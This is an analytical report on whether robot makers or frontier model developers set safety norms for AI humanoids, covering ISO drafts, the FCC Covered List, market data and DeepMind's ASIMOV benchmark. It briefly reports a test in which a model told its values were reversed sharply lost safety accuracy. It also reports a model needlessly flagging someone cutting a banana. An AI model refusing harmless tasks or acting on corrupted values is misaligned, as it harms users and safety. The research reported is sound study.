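# Who sets the safety rules for AI robots: the makers of the machines or the developers of the leading models

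## What a robot safety rule is and how it comes to bind

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, a drone or a car. It moves something, registers what changed and moves again, often before anyone could step in, whereas a chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do about it. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this closed loop to distinguish embodied AI from robotics in general in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety research in the field. A robot arm that repeats one programmed weld is not embodied AI, because it has learned nothing. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) add in *Embodied AI* that the term is partly a marketing technique for setting new products apart from older robots.

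Humanoid robots, which have arms, legs and roughly human proportions, raise this report's question most sharply. Chinese companies build most of them, but the most capable general AI models of the day, known as frontier models, come mostly from American companies. A humanoid that follows spoken instructions in a German warehouse may therefore have a Chinese body and an American model. Someone has to decide how fast it may move near a person and which instructions it should refuse, and who can decide that depends partly on how the machine is put together.

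### The layers of a humanoid

The bottom layer is the components, such as motors, gearboxes, batteries, cameras and chips. Many humanoids use integrated joints, which combine a motor, gearbox, position sensor and drive electronics that limit how hard the joint can push. Specialist suppliers sell such parts, though some robot makers build their own. Robot makers often buy the onboard computer as a module. *SoK*, a study of humanoid cybersecurity (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), gives Nvidia's Jetson Orin as an example.

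The robot maker assembles these parts into a body. In a machine meant for work near people, the body should include a safety controller, a separate small computer that monitors speed, position and force and can halt the motors whatever the rest of the software commands. The emergency stop also works at this level. Cutting the power stops an arm bolted to the floor, and its brakes hold it in place. A humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. A study group of the engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most existing robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stable at rest, and so do not consider this risk of falling.

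The motion controller is the software layer above the robot's body. It turns a command such as "half a metre forward" into joint movements many times a second and keeps the robot upright. The maker usually ships one, but a user can replace it. *HODAgent* (2026), a paper on humanoids that respond to people's requests, describes a G1 humanoid, made by the Chinese company Unitree, that runs a ready-made whole-body controller called SONIC. A planner sits above SONIC, and a general multimodal model above the planner chooses what to do. For walking, the model specifies only a distance or an angle of rotation. The safety checks run in the layers below the model, and its developer is not involved in them.

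The next layer up is the robot model, also called a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. In the G1 just described, a general model and a planner share this job. AI laboratories, chip companies and start-ups all supply robot models. Perlo and colleagues name Google's Gemini Robotics-ER, Nvidia's Isaac GR00T N1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL among those that advanced the field. Some of these are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run the trained parameters, and their developers may never learn which robots use them.

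The top layer is the cloud service, which delivers software updates, collects data from robots in use and sometimes does part of the computing. *ECHO* (2026) describes a humanoid in which a model running off the robot generates the movements, while an onboard controller tracks them and keeps the robot balanced. The robot maker, a model developer or a cloud company may run this service.

The number of layers is a matter of convenience. Feng and colleagues count four, and Surve and colleagues count seven. More importantly, each layer can have a different supplier, in a different country, and a rule written for one layer applies to the company that supplies it. For example, the body maker is responsible for a speed limit in the safety controller, while the model developer is mostly responsible for making the robot refuse dangerous instructions. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI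 is Governance Lag*, argues that this arrangement separates control from consequences, because a model or cloud provider can shape what the robot does while the injuries happen at the warehouse.

### Four kinds of safety norm

In this report, a safety norm is any rule, written or unwritten, about how makers must build a robot or how the robot must behave so that it does not harm people. Such norms bind in four ways.

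Laws bind companies directly. The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies generally from 20 January 2027, and a company that sells a humanoid robot in the EU after that must meet its requirements. Liu classes both the regulation and the EU's AI Act as binding legislation. The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in regulated products start in August 2028.

A formal standard is a technical document that the members of a standards body have agreed on. ISO 13482, for example, sets safety requirements for service robots. It is voluntary until a law, contract or buyer requires it.

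A condition of market access is a requirement that a seller must meet before selling a product. In the United States, most electronic devices, including robots, need an authorization from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates radio equipment. A car plant that accepts only robots with a certain certificate also imposes a condition of access. Such conditions usually rest on law, so the two kinds overlap. They are treated separately here because a condition of access applies before the sale, without anyone having to show harm, and because its content may be unrelated to the danger at hand.

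The last kind is the de facto rule, a practice that most machines follow because leading suppliers built it in. The closest thing to one in humanoids is probably ROS 2, an open-source software framework that often carries messages between a robot's sensors, planner and joints. No regulator chose ROS 2, but a developer who builds on it also adopts its way of deciding which programs may send commands to a joint. Surve and colleagues list command injection and control hijacking among the known attacks on insecure installations.

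Researchers disagree about how much of robot safety existing norms cover. Perlo and colleagues wrote in 2025 of an "alarming policy vacuum" on the safety of embodied AI, and recommended industry-led standards to provide clarity until slower legislation arrives. Liu argued a year later that there is no vacuum. He said the instruments exist but do different jobs, and nobody has joined them up. Liu is more convincing on factory robots, for which standards go back decades. Perlo and colleagues are closer to the truth on robots that balance, walk and take instructions in plain language, and the history of the draft meant to close part of the gap in rules for them supports this view.

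### From a working-group draft to a machine on sale

The draft, ISO 25785-1, covers the safety of industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. The members of ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, are national standards bodies, one for each country.

The process began with ISO's proposal for a new standard, which a British trade association for manufacturers circulated. The proposal points out that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't cover factories. Balancing robots were already in use at the time. Suppliers influence this first step just by having products in use, since without them there would be no gap to fill.

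Drafting started in July 2025 in a group of experts called Working Group 12. Novanta, a component supplier that takes part and so has an interest, describes the process in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. Manufacturers, safety engineers and other specialists debate the wording at meetings that last several days, and subgroups work in between. Werner's *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots* puts attendance at one meeting in Barcelona at 40 to 50. In a group that small, an engineer who comes every time and brings test data can probably get a number in the draft changed. Drafting looks like the step where a supplier has the most say.

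Much of the draft's effect depends on its scope. As ISO describes it, the draft covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out robots that rely solely on a human operator to control their speed and direction. So a humanoid that moves from a factory to a hotel lobby falls under ISO 13482 instead. The draft also doesn't cover the same robot if its maker sells it purely as a remote-controlled machine.

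In June 2026 the text was a committee draft, open for consultation inside ISO's robotics committee. After that it becomes a draft international standard, which needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that cast a vote, according to a bulletin from ISO (2026). The final draft needs the same level of approval. A larger market doesn't give a country more votes. China has one vote, though its industry ministry counts more than 400 Chinese humanoid models, over half of the world's total, as Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports. Companies have no vote, but they sit on the national committees that decide how a country votes.

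The process is slow. ISO's ballot on the draft revision of ISO 13482 closed on 19 November 2024 (ISO, 2024). In June 2026, nineteen months later, ISO still listed the final text as awaiting formal approval. Robots can go through several product generations in that time.

National adoption can start long before the ballots finish. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*, an entry in the German standards body's catalogue, shows that work on a European version of the humanoid draft began on 9 January 2026 and lists the German and European committees in charge. Serbia, which is outside the EU, opened its own project the same day. ISS's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1* (2026), the Serbian entry, marks the text as identical to the European and international ones. A supplier who wins an argument over the text in the working group therefore doesn't have to win it again in Serbia.

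A country can also write its own standards without an international ballot, and China uses both routes. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that China's market regulator approved six such standards in one batch, including requirements for how a humanoid perceives its surroundings. One of the drafters, Daimon, is a robot touch-sensing company. According to Xinhua, the industry ministry's August 2026 draft plan aims for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies promoting and implementing them.

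In Europe, a voluntary standard gains its force when the European Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A machine that meets the standard then counts as meeting the matching requirements of the law. The Serbian catalogue links the humanoid draft to the Machinery Regulation and marks a standard as "harmonized" only once it has been cited in the Journal. A maker may prove compliance another way, but then has to argue every point from scratch, which few would choose to do.

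The last step before a robot goes on sale is conformity assessment, the testing and paperwork that show a product meets the rules of a market. The maker regains a surprising amount of control here, because it writes the description of the robot's intended use. The humanoid draft covers hazards from that use and from misuse the maker could reasonably foresee. A narrow description, such as "for trained staff, in a fenced area", makes the assessment easier and leaves the buyer responsible for whatever happens outside the fence.

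### Equipment authorization and the Covered List

American equipment authorization works on another principle. eCFR's *Equipment Authorization Procedures*, the online text of the federal rules, gives the aim as efficient use of the radio spectrum, so that devices don't interfere with other people's signals. Safety was not the original purpose. Nobody may market a device that needs authorization until it has been authorized, and the eCFR definition of marketing covers advertising a device and importing it for sale as well as selling it.

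The FCC runs two procedures. For equipment that contains only digital circuitry, the responsible company in the United States checks compliance itself and keeps the test report on file. Anything that transmits, which includes any robot with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, normally needs certification. An accredited laboratory tests the device, and the company submits the results to a certification body that the FCC recognizes. The company also signs a statement that the equipment is not on the Covered List. If the certification body is satisfied, it issues a grant that covers every later unit identical to the sample.

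The Covered List is the FCC's list of communications equipment and services judged a risk to national security. It takes effect through the signed statement, which a company cannot truthfully sign if its product is on the list. The rules also forbid authorizing such a product, even if it passes every radio test. The prohibition extends to equipment that would otherwise be exempt from authorization. Since nearly everything electronic emits some radio energy, a rule about interference can now keep almost any new device out of the country.

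According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the agency can add equipment to the list only at the direction of national security authorities, and must add what they determine to be a risk. For years the entries named particular companies, such as the telecom manufacturer Huawei. *Covered List Roundup*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a shift, beginning in December 2025, to whole categories of foreign-produced goods, first drones and later others, including mobile robots.

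After a listing, models that already hold an authorization stay on sale, but, as Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes, any new model or variant needs a new authorization. This gradually excludes a robot maker that releases a better version every year. Exclusion can also be quick, because the FCC (2025) adopted a procedure for stopping further imports and sales of listed equipment that it had authorized earlier.

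Authorization involves no test of whether a robot can hurt someone, sets no speed limit and requires no emergency stop. It can still affect safety by determining which makers' robots, with which built-in behaviors, Americans work next to.

### The question and the three tests

When an AI robot works outside the country that built its body or trained its model, does a lead in making robots, or a lead in the models that steer them, determine the safety norms it follows there? Possibly neither does, because the importing market sets them.

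Much of the disagreement over who determines robot safety rules comes from people using "determine" to mean different things. This report therefore applies three tests to every rule it discusses: who drafted it and whose name it was published under, who follows it outside the author's own market, and whether machines behave differently because of it.

The tests can give different results for the same rule. The Covered List has clear authors, the American security agencies, but it binds only what companies sell in the United States. It affects which robots are present there, but not how they move. Nobody wrote ROS 2 as a safety rule, yet it runs in robots from several countries and affects what they accept as a command. ISO 25785-1 has an international group of authors, and countries that had little part in the drafting are already preparing to adopt it. Its effect on machines is unknown because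 there is no final text yet.

The last test is the hardest to apply, because a standard that merely records what the leading makers already do will have near-perfect compliance but no effect. Finding an effect requires a comparison, such as the same model before and after the rule, or the units a company sells in a market that requires a feature and those it sells where no one requires it. If the second group also has the feature, the rule has spread beyond the market that imposed it.

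## The case that the makers of the robots set the rules

Most buyers use a machine as it comes. If that holds for humanoids, the companies that build most of them also decide how most of them behave, such as how fast they walk near people or what they do when the connection drops. Nobody in the importing country has to agree to these choices. Chinese companies build nearly all humanoids, so the safety norms followed in practice would come from Shanghai and Hangzhou, wherever the standards committees meet.

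### Who holds the view

Hardly anyone states it in full. Its parts come from people who are mostly thinking about something else.

The economic part of the case comes from think tanks. The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin argues in *Embodied AI: China's ambitious path to transform its robotics industry* (2026) that China's strength in hardware could bring economies of scale and, in the long run, dominance of the market, much as happened with electric cars. MERICS doesn't extend this argument to safety rules. Cheung (2026) comes closer to doing so in *The Deployment Gap*, an essay for the Wilson Center in Washington. He writes that a robot needs data from repeated use in real places to learn how much force to apply and how to work safely around people. If he is right, robots will learn safe behavior first in the country that has the most of them at work, but he doesn't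 conclude that other countries will have to copy that behavior.

Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, has said that humanoids need industry-wide standards to do real work, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). He and Peng Zhihui, a co-founder of Unitree's main rival AgiBot, are both deputy directors of HEIS, the Chinese industry ministry's standards committee for humanoids. So the two largest makers want a say in the rules. Wang's stated reason was to help robots complete long tasks, and he made no claim about other countries.

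Judging by their policy, American officials also seem to hold a version of this view. In July 2026 the FCC put foreign-made humanoids on its Covered List. *China is threatening retaliation over the U.S. ban on foreign humanoid robots* (Tolomia, 2026) reports the finding behind the decision, which was that outsiders could use such robots to watch Americans or seize control of the machines, and that dependence on overseas manufacturing is itself a risk. Much of that worry makes sense only if the country of manufacture keeps some say over what a robot does after the sale. However, the officials were concerned with spying and sabotage, not with how hard a robot may push.

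### How big the lead is

The usual figure for China's share of the humanoid robot market, about 85%, describes 2025 and comes from research by the bank Barclays. Chan (2026) reported it for the Associated Press in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*. Tolomia repeated it in July 2026 and credited the Associated Press.

Other counts are higher. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up 432% in a year, with 95% from Chinese companies. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted a little over 22,000 for the same months. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a total of about 19,100. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and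 Zhang, 2026) reports a Chinese industry committee's claim of more than 40,000 from China alone. The estimates differ by a factor of two, which suggests that the counters don't agree on what a humanoid is, but they do agree that Chinese companies make most of them.

In the newest count, from 4 December 2026, DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) cites Counterpoint's figures of over 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter and over 38,000 in nine months.

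China had more than 140 humanoid makers and 330 models in 2025, Chan reports, citing the industry ministry, but two companies dominate. AgiBot built its 10,000th humanoid on 30 March 2026, three months after its 5,000th, according to Robotics and Automation News. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that it had built 20,000 by September. For the first half of the year, Counterpoint credits AgiBot with about 9,700 shipments and Unitree with over 7,000, together 74% of its world total. IDC's figures for the pair, over 8,600 and roughly 5,000, come to about 55%. Tesla and the American start-up Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer in all of 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, which Chan cites. So engineering decisions at two companies affect somewhere between half and three quarters of new humanoids.

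Most of these robots stay in China, however. IDC attributes 77.9% of first-half shipments to China. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) treats this as the share that China shipped, while Koetsier treats it as the share that Chinese customers bought, which fits better with 95% Chinese production. On Koetsier's reading, about 22% of the robots, some 5,500, went to buyers elsewhere. Non-Chinese makers built only 5% of the world total, or about 1,250. Even if they sold all of those outside China, at least three quarters of the humanoids bought there were Chinese. This share matters more than the 95% to the question of whose norms a robot follows abroad.

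The evidence from factory robots is more mixed. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports a record 5 million in use worldwide in 2025 and 354,000 installed in China that year, 59% of all new installations. China had 2,027,000 in use in 2024 (China Daily, 2025), about 4.5 times as many as Japan, according to the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). China leads mainly in using robots. Chinese makers outsold foreign ones in China for the first time in 2024, but MERICS notes that ABB and Fanuc still dominate the expensive end of the market.

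### Limits that leave the factory with the robot

The most direct way for a maker to set a rule is to build it into the robot. The drive electronics in a joint control the current to the motor, and the current largely determines how hard the joint can turn. Capping that current limits how hard the robot can push, whether or not it can tell what it is pushing. This is useful because humanoids have a poor sense of touch. Peng calls the lack of standardized touch sensors a serious bottleneck, according to Robotics and Automation News, which adds that a robot might crush a hand without registering it. A cap on force limits the damage in such a case, though the robot still wouldn't sense it.

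The maker also decides what the robot does when something fails. A robot that loses its connection can freeze, sit down or lower its arms, and an engineer at the company usually chooses the response long before the robot reaches a customer. HEIS's 2026 standard system covers emergency stops, force limits and a safe fallback state, so Chinese makers may settle on similar choices.

Buyers abroad then get the fallback the maker chose. A warehouse in Hamburg could ask for a different one, but it would need to know that an alternative exists and persuade the maker to support it for an order of perhaps ten robots.

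The case that makers set the rules is weaker for a robot's higher-level software than for its hardware. A buyer who replaces the walking software also removes any speed limit that exists only there, while a limit built into the joint is much harder to remove. Makers' rules are therefore most effective at limiting force and least effective at governing the robot's judgment.

### Cheap robots and the usual design

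The average humanoid sold for just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026, down from around $37,000 a year earlier, according to Koetsier. Unitree's G1 costs far less, at about €11,650 according to MERICS, which lists Tesla's Optimus at €25,800 and the Atlas, from the American company Boston Dynamics, at over €120,000. The comparison favors the G1 because it is a small robot, but the price difference will still matter to a university with one grant to spend.

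An affordable robot's design becomes a norm through the people who learn on it. A laboratory buys the robot it can afford, its students write code that assumes that robot's joint ranges and stopping behavior, and other laboratories want to reuse the code. Counterpoint finds that the G1 is Unitree's main seller and is strongest in research and education, and that mature software tools help it keep that position. A new manufacturer that wants those customers has a reason to make its own robot respond to commands in much the same way.

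Habits that form around a small, cheap robot may not carry over to a large one, though. A falling G1 is mostly a nuisance, but a full-sized factory humanoid can break someone's leg if it falls, and it needs a different plan for power failure. Large humanoids are also still too expensive for any design to have won in factories on price. MERICS puts the average industrial model in China at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, and cites the brokerage Guotai Securities' estimate that the break-even price is 160,000 yuan, or two years of a worker's wages.

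### Faults that only a large fleet reveals

Some faults are so rare that a small maker may never see them. Suppose a defect makes a robot fall without warning once in every ten million hours of operation. A company with 300 robots, each working eight hours a day, logs 2,400 hours a day and would wait more than eleven years, on average, to see the fault. A company with 10,000 robots on the same schedule would wait about four months.

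Showing that a fault is rare takes longer still. By a standard rule of thumb, a company that has seen no failures in *n* hours can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3/*n* per hour. To show that its robots fall this way less than once in ten million hours, the large company needs about a year without such a fall, while the small company needs thirty-four years. These rates are invented, but the fleet sizes are roughly those of the American and Chinese makers. A regulator who wants evidence about rare accidents would have to ask the companies whose robots have run for enough hours to provide it.

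In practice the advantage is smaller, because it depends on what the robots are doing. Counterpoint reports that AgiBot's X2 is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots for shows. A robot that dances for ten minutes a night adds few hours of operation and almost no encounters with careless strangers. MERICS adds that humanoids in impressive demonstrations seldom act on their own, since the makers have either scripted the moves or put a person at the controls.

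A Chinese government program from June 2026 addresses this weakness. According to Cheung, the industry ministry and the agency that oversees state-owned companies launched a nationwide effort to move humanoids from exhibition halls into factories, hospitals and shops. By the end of 2026 they plan to identify more than 100 valuable uses and to have the capacity to deploy tens of thousands of humanoids, which is a softer target than deploying them. Provinces and state companies must provide real workplaces, pair robot makers with users, and check whether the machines improve productivity, reliability and safety. Similar sites then copy whatever worked.

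If a state power company accepts a humanoid at one substation on the condition that it keeps two metres from staff, other substations will probably adopt both the robot and the condition. The program could produce practical safety rules faster than any committee. But the customer, and ultimately the Chinese state, would set those rules, and the maker would adapt its machine to them. State-owned companies were already a large part of the market. Chan cites Morgan Stanley's finding that they placed many of the Chinese orders in 2025, which totalled more than 2 billion yuan.

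### Parts that other makers have to buy

A robot maker outside China can still depend on Chinese parts. According to MERICS, China has 63% of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid components, including makers of many kinds of actuators, the units that move the joints. Parts differ in how much of a safety rule comes with them.

Strong motors need permanent magnets made with rare earths, which China supplies. China can use its control of magnets to hold up a foreign robot maker, for instance through export licences, but the magnets contain no rules for how the robot should behave.

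Whoever chooses the gear ratio in a robot's joints partly determines how much a collision hurts. A gearbox with ratio *N* lets a small, fast motor turn a joint slowly and with force, but it also multiplies the inertia of the motor's spinning core, as felt by someone pushing on the arm, by *N* squared. At a ratio of 10, the core resists a push 100 times as strongly as it would without gears, and at a ratio of 100, 10,000 times as strongly. In a collision, this resistance adds to that of the arm's own weight before any software can react.

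Some joints use a screw to turn the motor's rotation into a straight push, and it is China that depends on other countries for these screws. Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of the special ball screws used for precise positioning in robots, MERICS reports. A Chinese ranking that MERICS cites gives Japan an A for key components overall, China and Europe a B each, and the United States a C.

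The integrated joint is the robot part best suited to carrying built-in safety rules, because its electronics come with a force limit and a preset response to lost commands. An American start-up that buys joints in Shenzhen gets these settings with them. It may be able to change some, but under deadline it will probably change only those that hurt performance.

Cost is the main reason to buy in China. Local parts help make Chinese robots at least 20% cheaper than foreign models on average, according to the Morgan Stanley estimate that Chan reports. MERICS says hardware-focused companies such as Unitree can develop products at less than half the price of their foreign competitors.

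### Increasing returns

The theory behind this is increasing returns, in which each sale makes the next one easier. In much of economics, expansion gets harder as it goes on, as when a farmer plants the best field first and then has to use worse ones. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in the 1980s how increasing returns can settle a contest between technologies early, and not always in favor of the better one.

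In his model, two designs, A and B, compete for buyers. Each buyer's payoff is how well a design suits them plus a bonus *r* for every unit of that design already sold. A buyer who prefers B by an amount *g* will still choose A once A leads by more than *g*/*r* units. From then on, buyers who prefer B also buy A, so A's lead keeps growing, and B can't recover without outside help such as a subsidy or a ban on A.

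For humanoid robots, the bonus comes from falling unit costs, shared software, trained staff and fault data. Cheung calls the data part a flywheel because working robots produce data that improves the robots, and better robots are a safer purchase for the next customer.

The model doesn't fit safety well, because the bonus protects whatever is hard to change. A developer who has spent a year writing code for the G1 won't switch robots, but can lower a speed limit in an afternoon. Increasing returns could therefore lock in the joints, the software interface and perhaps the way the robot falls, while leaving regulators free to set the adjustable limits.

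Lock-in does not favor safe designs either. MERICS describes Chinese makers as burning money in a price war. A separate safety controller adds cost, and if the design that wins on price lacks one, the practice of leaving it out will spread around the world.

### A small market, much of it on stage

Critics point out that all of this rests on very few machines. Counterpoint expects humanoid shipments to rise 210% to over 50,000 in 2026, which implies about 16,000 in 2025. Adding the 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026 gives an installed base of perhaps 55,000, assuming they all still work. That is about 1% of the number of industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics does not expect mass adoption of humanoids as general factory helpers or in private homes in the near or medium term.

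Defenders reply that norms form early, while a technology is small, and Arthur's model gives them some support. But in that model the early lead must be large compared with what comes later. IDC now forecasts more than 750,000 shipments in 2030, TechNode reports. At that rate makers would ship as many humanoids in a month as exist today, and a country that brought in a strict rule before then would have few older robots to deal with. The early lead matters more for the habits it forms among suppliers, programmers and component makers than for the number of robots it puts into use.

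Critics also doubt that the robots' current uses could give rise to safety norms. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at the think tank New America, considers most humanoids "performative rather than functional," in Chan's paraphrase. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the robots deployed in 2025 were used for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Koetsier puts the share in labs, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centers at 69% in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8% a year earlier. Counterpoint finds over 60% in entertainment, research and data production, 13% in manufacturing and 5% in warehouses. A count reported by TechNode in August puts over 70% in industrial and commercial use, but the commercial category may include robots hired for shows.

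The trend supports the case for the makers. According to DIGITIMES, growth in the third quarter came mainly from shops, theme parks and public venues. For example, an AgiBot robot gives tea ceremony demonstrations at a theme park in Zhuhai. Such robots are still used for display, but visitors, including children, are now close to them. The ISO draft for balancing robots doesn't apply in these places, so much of a visitor's protection comes from the maker's default settings.

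The hardest objection to answer is that selling a large share of the robots doesn't amount to setting the rules for them. If 140 Chinese makers each choose their own limits, the result is 140 different practices. The concentration of the market partly answers this, since AgiBot and Unitree could create a common practice just by making similar choices. Another objection is that most of the leading Chinese makers rely on Nvidia's chips and software, so they don't control everything their robots do. Defenders can fairly reply that a force cap in the joint works the same way whoever supplied the chip.

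But even a practice that AgiBot and Unitree share would count as a rule abroad only if the robots they sell there also followed it, and shipment counts can't show that. Better evidence would come from comparing the joint limits and falls of a G1 bought in Hangzhou with those of one bought in Hamburg. The evidence would be stronger still if an American maker copied Unitree's stop behavior without Chinese law requiring it.

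## The case that the developers of the leading models set the rules

A force cap in a robot's joints won't stop it from handing a toddler a cup of hot coffee, which can burn the child even if the arm moves slowly and hits no one. To refuse, the robot has to interpret the request, detect the toddler and recognize the danger. In a humanoid that takes spoken instructions, the model does this. So once people can ask a robot for anything they can put into words, the company that trained its model has a large say in which requests it refuses, when it stops and whose orders it follows.

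The question of whose orders a robot should follow is easy to overlook. A robot in a shop hears the manager, customers and children, and its joint settings don't help it tell them apart.

The argument also depends on one model being able to run many different robots. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that a Google DeepMind model learns to control an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe the laboratory's reasoning model, which watches through the cameras, talks to people, plans the task and hands over the movement to whichever model controls the robot. A programmer lists what the robot can do, such as moving to a place or gripping an object, as functions that ER 2 may call. If ER 2 doesn't call the function that moves an arm,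 the arm stays still, whoever built it. A refusal trained into ER 2 could therefore apply to every robot it directs without any committee agreeing to it.

### Who holds the view

Google DeepMind comes closest to making this case. Parada, of Google DeepMind, calls Gemini Robotics 2 "the intelligence layer" for the next generation of robots and argues that robots of every shape and size need such models. But this claim is about what robots can do, not who should set their safety rules, and the company has a commercial interest in it.

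The safety version of this case comes from a paper by the same laboratory, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. In it, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) propose giving different models one shared list of behavior rules, much as a society has shared laws. But they decline to recommend a universal list, because rules have to fit different legal and cultural settings. They expect people to review the rules and edit them for each place, since a factory might tell its robots to freeze when anyone approaches but a hospital could not. The developer would supply the method and a first draft, which would still give it considerable influence if most customers left the draft unchanged.

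*Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, argues that general AI agents, which can already operate many digital tools, may soon be able to operate any physical robot too. In that case, the developers of general models would set the rules, even if they had no robotics division. The essay concedes that such agents are slow between commands and may be less reliable than established robot software where safety is at stake.

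### Four ways to write a rule into a model

Some of the rules for a robot come from the general model it is built on. ER 2 is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), reports that the two models comply about equally well with Google's policies on harmful content. Those policies cover matters such as hate speech and personal information, and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the technical report on an earlier version, applies them to the robot's conversations with people.

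Further training adds rules about physical harm. A developer can also write rules in plain language and put them in front of every request, where the operator can read and change them.

The third way developers set rules is through their terms of use. The ER 2 card forbids using the robotics models for safety-critical work, which it defines to include healthcare, transportation and other areas where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Read literally, that covers many of the places where humanoids would work beside people. Google can partly enforce the ban because customers use ER 2 through an online interface that Google runs. But the clause does more to shift responsibility to customers than to make robots safer.

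The fourth way developers set the rules is to publish a safety test. A developer that decides what a test measures also decides what its rivals must get right to look safe. DeepMind's ASIMOV test is the best-documented example.

### From a photograph to a robot constitution

Sermanet and colleagues released the first ASIMOV benchmark in March 2025, naming it after Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer whose Three Laws of Robotics forbid a robot to harm people. It tests semantic safety, meaning the common-sense limits that nobody could list in full, such as keeping soft toys off a hot stove.

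The process starts with an ordinary photograph of a home or office. A model suggests a worrying addition, such as a small child beside the robot, and an image generator adds it. The first model then writes both harmless and harmful instructions for the new scene, along with a rule that would prevent the harm. One such rule is "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being." For another part of the benchmark, the researchers had a model turn injury reports from about 100 American hospitals into similar questions.

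Software then merges the rules from the photographs into what the researchers call a constitution, a list in plain language that the model reads before judging a request. The software can also amend the list by having a model repeatedly invent a situation in which a rule gives the wrong answer and rewrite the rule to cover it. For example, Asimov's first law, taken strictly, would forbid life-saving surgery, so the amended version refers to minimizing harm.

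A model sees a scene and an instruction and judges whether the instruction is undesirable. Its score is how often it agrees with human raters, and guessing scores about 50%. On the injury questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 89.7% with no constitution and 94.7% with a generated list of six rules. It scored 87.6% with Asimov's laws, slightly worse than with no rules.

The researchers also told the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed, but that it must still obey any constitution it had. Across the whole benchmark, its score fell from 83.6% to 33.6% without a constitution, but only from 87.7% to 80.9% with the best one. Written rules seem to add little when a model's values are sound and a lot when they are corrupted. The comparison somewhat overstates their benefit, because the model without a constitution got a vaguer question. The best constitution is also almost 300,000 characters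 long, about the length of a short novel, which is a lot for a robot to reread before a simple task. A 32-rule version, 24 times shorter, averaged 82.3% over the two conditions, against 84.3% for the long one.

People labeled only 1,140 of the benchmark's nearly three million instructions. In a live demonstration, the model flagged someone cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. The researchers offer the constitutions for research only, not for any use that needs a safety guarantee.

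DeepMind's first robotics models apparently got most of their ability to recognize dangers such as hot stoves from general training. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the report on those models, describes training the reasoning model on ASIMOV questions, after which it scored about the same as the general Gemini 2.0 Flash. This supports the case for the leading model developers, since they are ahead in general training.

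### Teaching a robot its own limits

The second version, from September 2025, is harder. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents 319 text scenarios based on injury reports, 287 short generated videos, some of which end in an injury, and 164 images, each paired with a physical limit of the robot. One such limit is that the robot needs two arms to lift anything between 10 and 20 kilograms and can't lift more than 20. The model has to point at the objects the robot may lift.

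The best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic correctly identified the likely injury in a text scenario 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging how an action would change the risk, where the top score was 74%. GPT-5 was 40% less accurate at recognizing risks on video than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% less accurate. In 56% of the videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified, to within half a second, the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury. The models did worst at staying within the robot's own limits, which they broke in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

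Jindal and colleagues then showed how easily a developer can train a model to follow such a rule. They took 200 pairs of images and limits and wrote out the correct reasoning for each: list the objects, mark the ones the limit allows, and point only at those. They added these examples to the training of a Gemini robotics model, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model was penalized for pointing at a forbidden object. The trained model committed fewer violations than any of the major models, and its pointing accuracy hardly changed.

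That is the clearest evidence that a developer can write a safety rule and change a model's behavior with it. But the behavior was pointing at things in pictures, and a robot that points correctly may still drop the box. Some of the rules also came from outside DeepMind. Jindal and colleagues drew on ISO's standards for industrial and collaborative robots when they chose which limits to test, so some of the model's norms began in the same committees that write rules for machines. The injuries it was trained to predict came from American emergency rooms.

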